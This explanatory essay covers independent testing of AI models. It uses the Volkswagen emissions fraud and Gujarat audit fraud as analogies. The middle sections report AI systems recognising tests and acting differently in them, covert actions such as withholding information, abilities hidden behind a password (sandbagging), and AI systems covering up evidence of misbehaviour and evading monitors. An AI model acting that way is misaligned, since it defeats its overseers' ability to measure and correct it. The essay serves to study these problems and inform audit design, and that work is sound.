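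An auditor faces the same choice as a country deciding whether to cheat. If repeat checks expose 20 percent of false passes, deterring him requires that he lose at least five times as much when caught as he gains from a false pass, counting any future business it brings. Assigning auditors at random reduces the gain, because a lenient auditor can't expect the same factory to hire him again. Paying auditors for accuracy increases what they lose if they are caught.

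Gujarat's rules would be harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced models. A tester that offends one large developer could therefore lose much of its future work. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from developers needs them to give it access to their models, and that dependence can corrupt its testing just as fees can.

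### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Even honest testers can get misleading results if a product can detect that it is being tested. For years American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully when these matched the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with such software worldwide.

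The test cars and the cars in the showrooms ran the same software, so even a hash check would not have exposed the fraud. Nobody swapped the cars or altered the readings. The laboratory result was accurate, but it was almost useless for judging pollution on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. Their 2014 report showed two Volkswagens emitting 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly kept within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. The European Union has required road tests for new types of car since 2017.

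### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to cheat emissions tests. This could happen, perhaps, because the model's training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. The developer can then mislead its rival even while reporting every result honestly.

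In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would assign the higher probability to the test transcript 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the human comparison group scored 92 percent.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, examined this with OpenAI in a 2025 study mentioned in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its users. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the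 researchers found that such remarks made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

Apollo encountered the problem again in early 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way.

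Measuring this awareness is difficult. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a model's score depends partly on which other model produced the examples of real use. This choice accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in their measurements and could change which model ranked as most aware. A question that revealed awareness well in one model could give near-chance results in another, so a low score may mean only that the researchers asked the wrong question.

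Tests can understate how dangerous a model is if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. The measured rate is then 0.4 percent, and the model passes a limit of 1 percent. A tester who knew the recognition rate could correct for it. But if the model recognised 99 percent of tests, 1,000 tests would probably find no dangerous acts, and the tester would have no measured rate to correct.

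One response is to examine actual use, as the West Virginia researchers did. A random sample of 1,000 real tasks would include about 20 dangerous acts by this model. As part of its current work at OpenAI, Apollo looks for cases where models try to undermine safeguards while OpenAI's own staff are using the models.

Sampling works less well for rare events. Inspectors would have to sample about three million tasks for a 95 percent chance of including an act that happens once in a million, and someone would still have to recognise it. Sampling also finds harm only after it has happened, and ordinary use doesn't reveal abilities nobody has asked for. If no customer tries to make a biological weapon, real conversations won't show whether the model could help someone make one.

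The records may not be reliable either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In separate three-week exercises, its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents and found new weaknesses in both. Unlike a Volkswagen, which couldn't detect the portable meter in its boot, a capable model might learn how its developer monitors it.

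Testers need to do more than ask questions to find a model's hidden abilities. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a tester has drawn out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model. Further training would at least make abilities harder to hide, but it requires access that a rival government would be reluctant to give.

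### Companies and governments that have tested each other's models

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that in 2025 each company ran its own tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved as its own models, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for harmful help.

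A competitor has the opposite bias to a Gujarat auditor because it gains if its rival looks bad, which makes Anthropic's praise for o3 more believable. But each company also had reason to be polite, because the other was about to publish a report on it. The results had little practical effect, partly because both companies had released newer models before the results appeared. Access also depended on goodwill. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms.

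Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes depend less on AI developers for money. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A wider network of institutes then ran joint exercises, partly to learn how differences in method affect results. Governments choose the testers, but developers decide whether to take part, and the institutes can't block a release. China doesn't belong to the network, so these exercises offer little experience of testing between rival countries.

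### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 see far more. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly question the removal, so readers can learn that something is missing and ask why.

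Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and the Gujarat results support this argument.

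The nonprofits in Anthropic's plans would use their own funds. METR received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so outside money can pay for serious work. This outside funding serves a similar purpose to the central pool in Gujarat, though Anthropic still chose METR.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may say when OpenAI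 has refused to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide much less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of a safety research group points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

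Outside researchers need time as well as access. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's team of six will have four months.

A bad result in any of these arrangements leads mainly to a critical report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but in an agreement between rival countries it would use up some of the time available to respond.

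### From promises to laws

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six American companies promised to undergo independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its new agreements support its commitments under the Accord. The companies can therefore meet the promise with assessors they choose and terms they negotiate. The Accord is voluntary, so there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

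An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, can make assessment mandatory. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to submit audits, and many submitted false ones. A law therefore has to specify who chooses and pays the auditor. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had developers hire their own auditors.

The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires very large online platforms to pay for their own yearly audits, but it tries to limit the conflict of interest. An auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and it cannot audit the platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules remove some of the rewards for leniency, but a lenient auditor can still hope that the platform will hire it again the next year.

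| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The two companies, by agreement | Apparently each company for its own tests | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | A published report |
| Government institutes | Governments, if the developer agrees to take part | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes before release | Advice to the developer, often with a published report |
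| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Anthropic pays Accenture, while nonprofits use their own funds | From selected documents to nearly what an employee sees | Usually a published report, sometimes with removals |
| White House Accord | In practice, the developer | Left to the companies and testers | Whatever they negotiate | No legal penalty |
| EU platform audits | The platform | The platform | All relevant data and premises | The platform must respond within a month, and regulators can fine it for breaking the law |

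The United States and China could borrow more from Gujarat. Each government might nominate several teams, and a public draw would pick one to test each new model. A team from the other country would then repeat a random fifth of the tests. A team that falsified one test would have a 20 percent chance of exposure, rising to 67 percent if it falsified five. An exposed team would also need to lose something valuable, such as its place in the pool. Since the repeat tests would expose exaggerated dangers as well as false passes, a team would have little reason to fail a rival's model unfairly.

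The two governments would have to decide in advance what happens when a model fails a test. If failure leads only to a report, a developer loses little and has little reason to cheat. Delaying the release of a model worth billions of dollars would make cheating much more tempting, so the checks on the model, the tester and the test would all have to be stronger.
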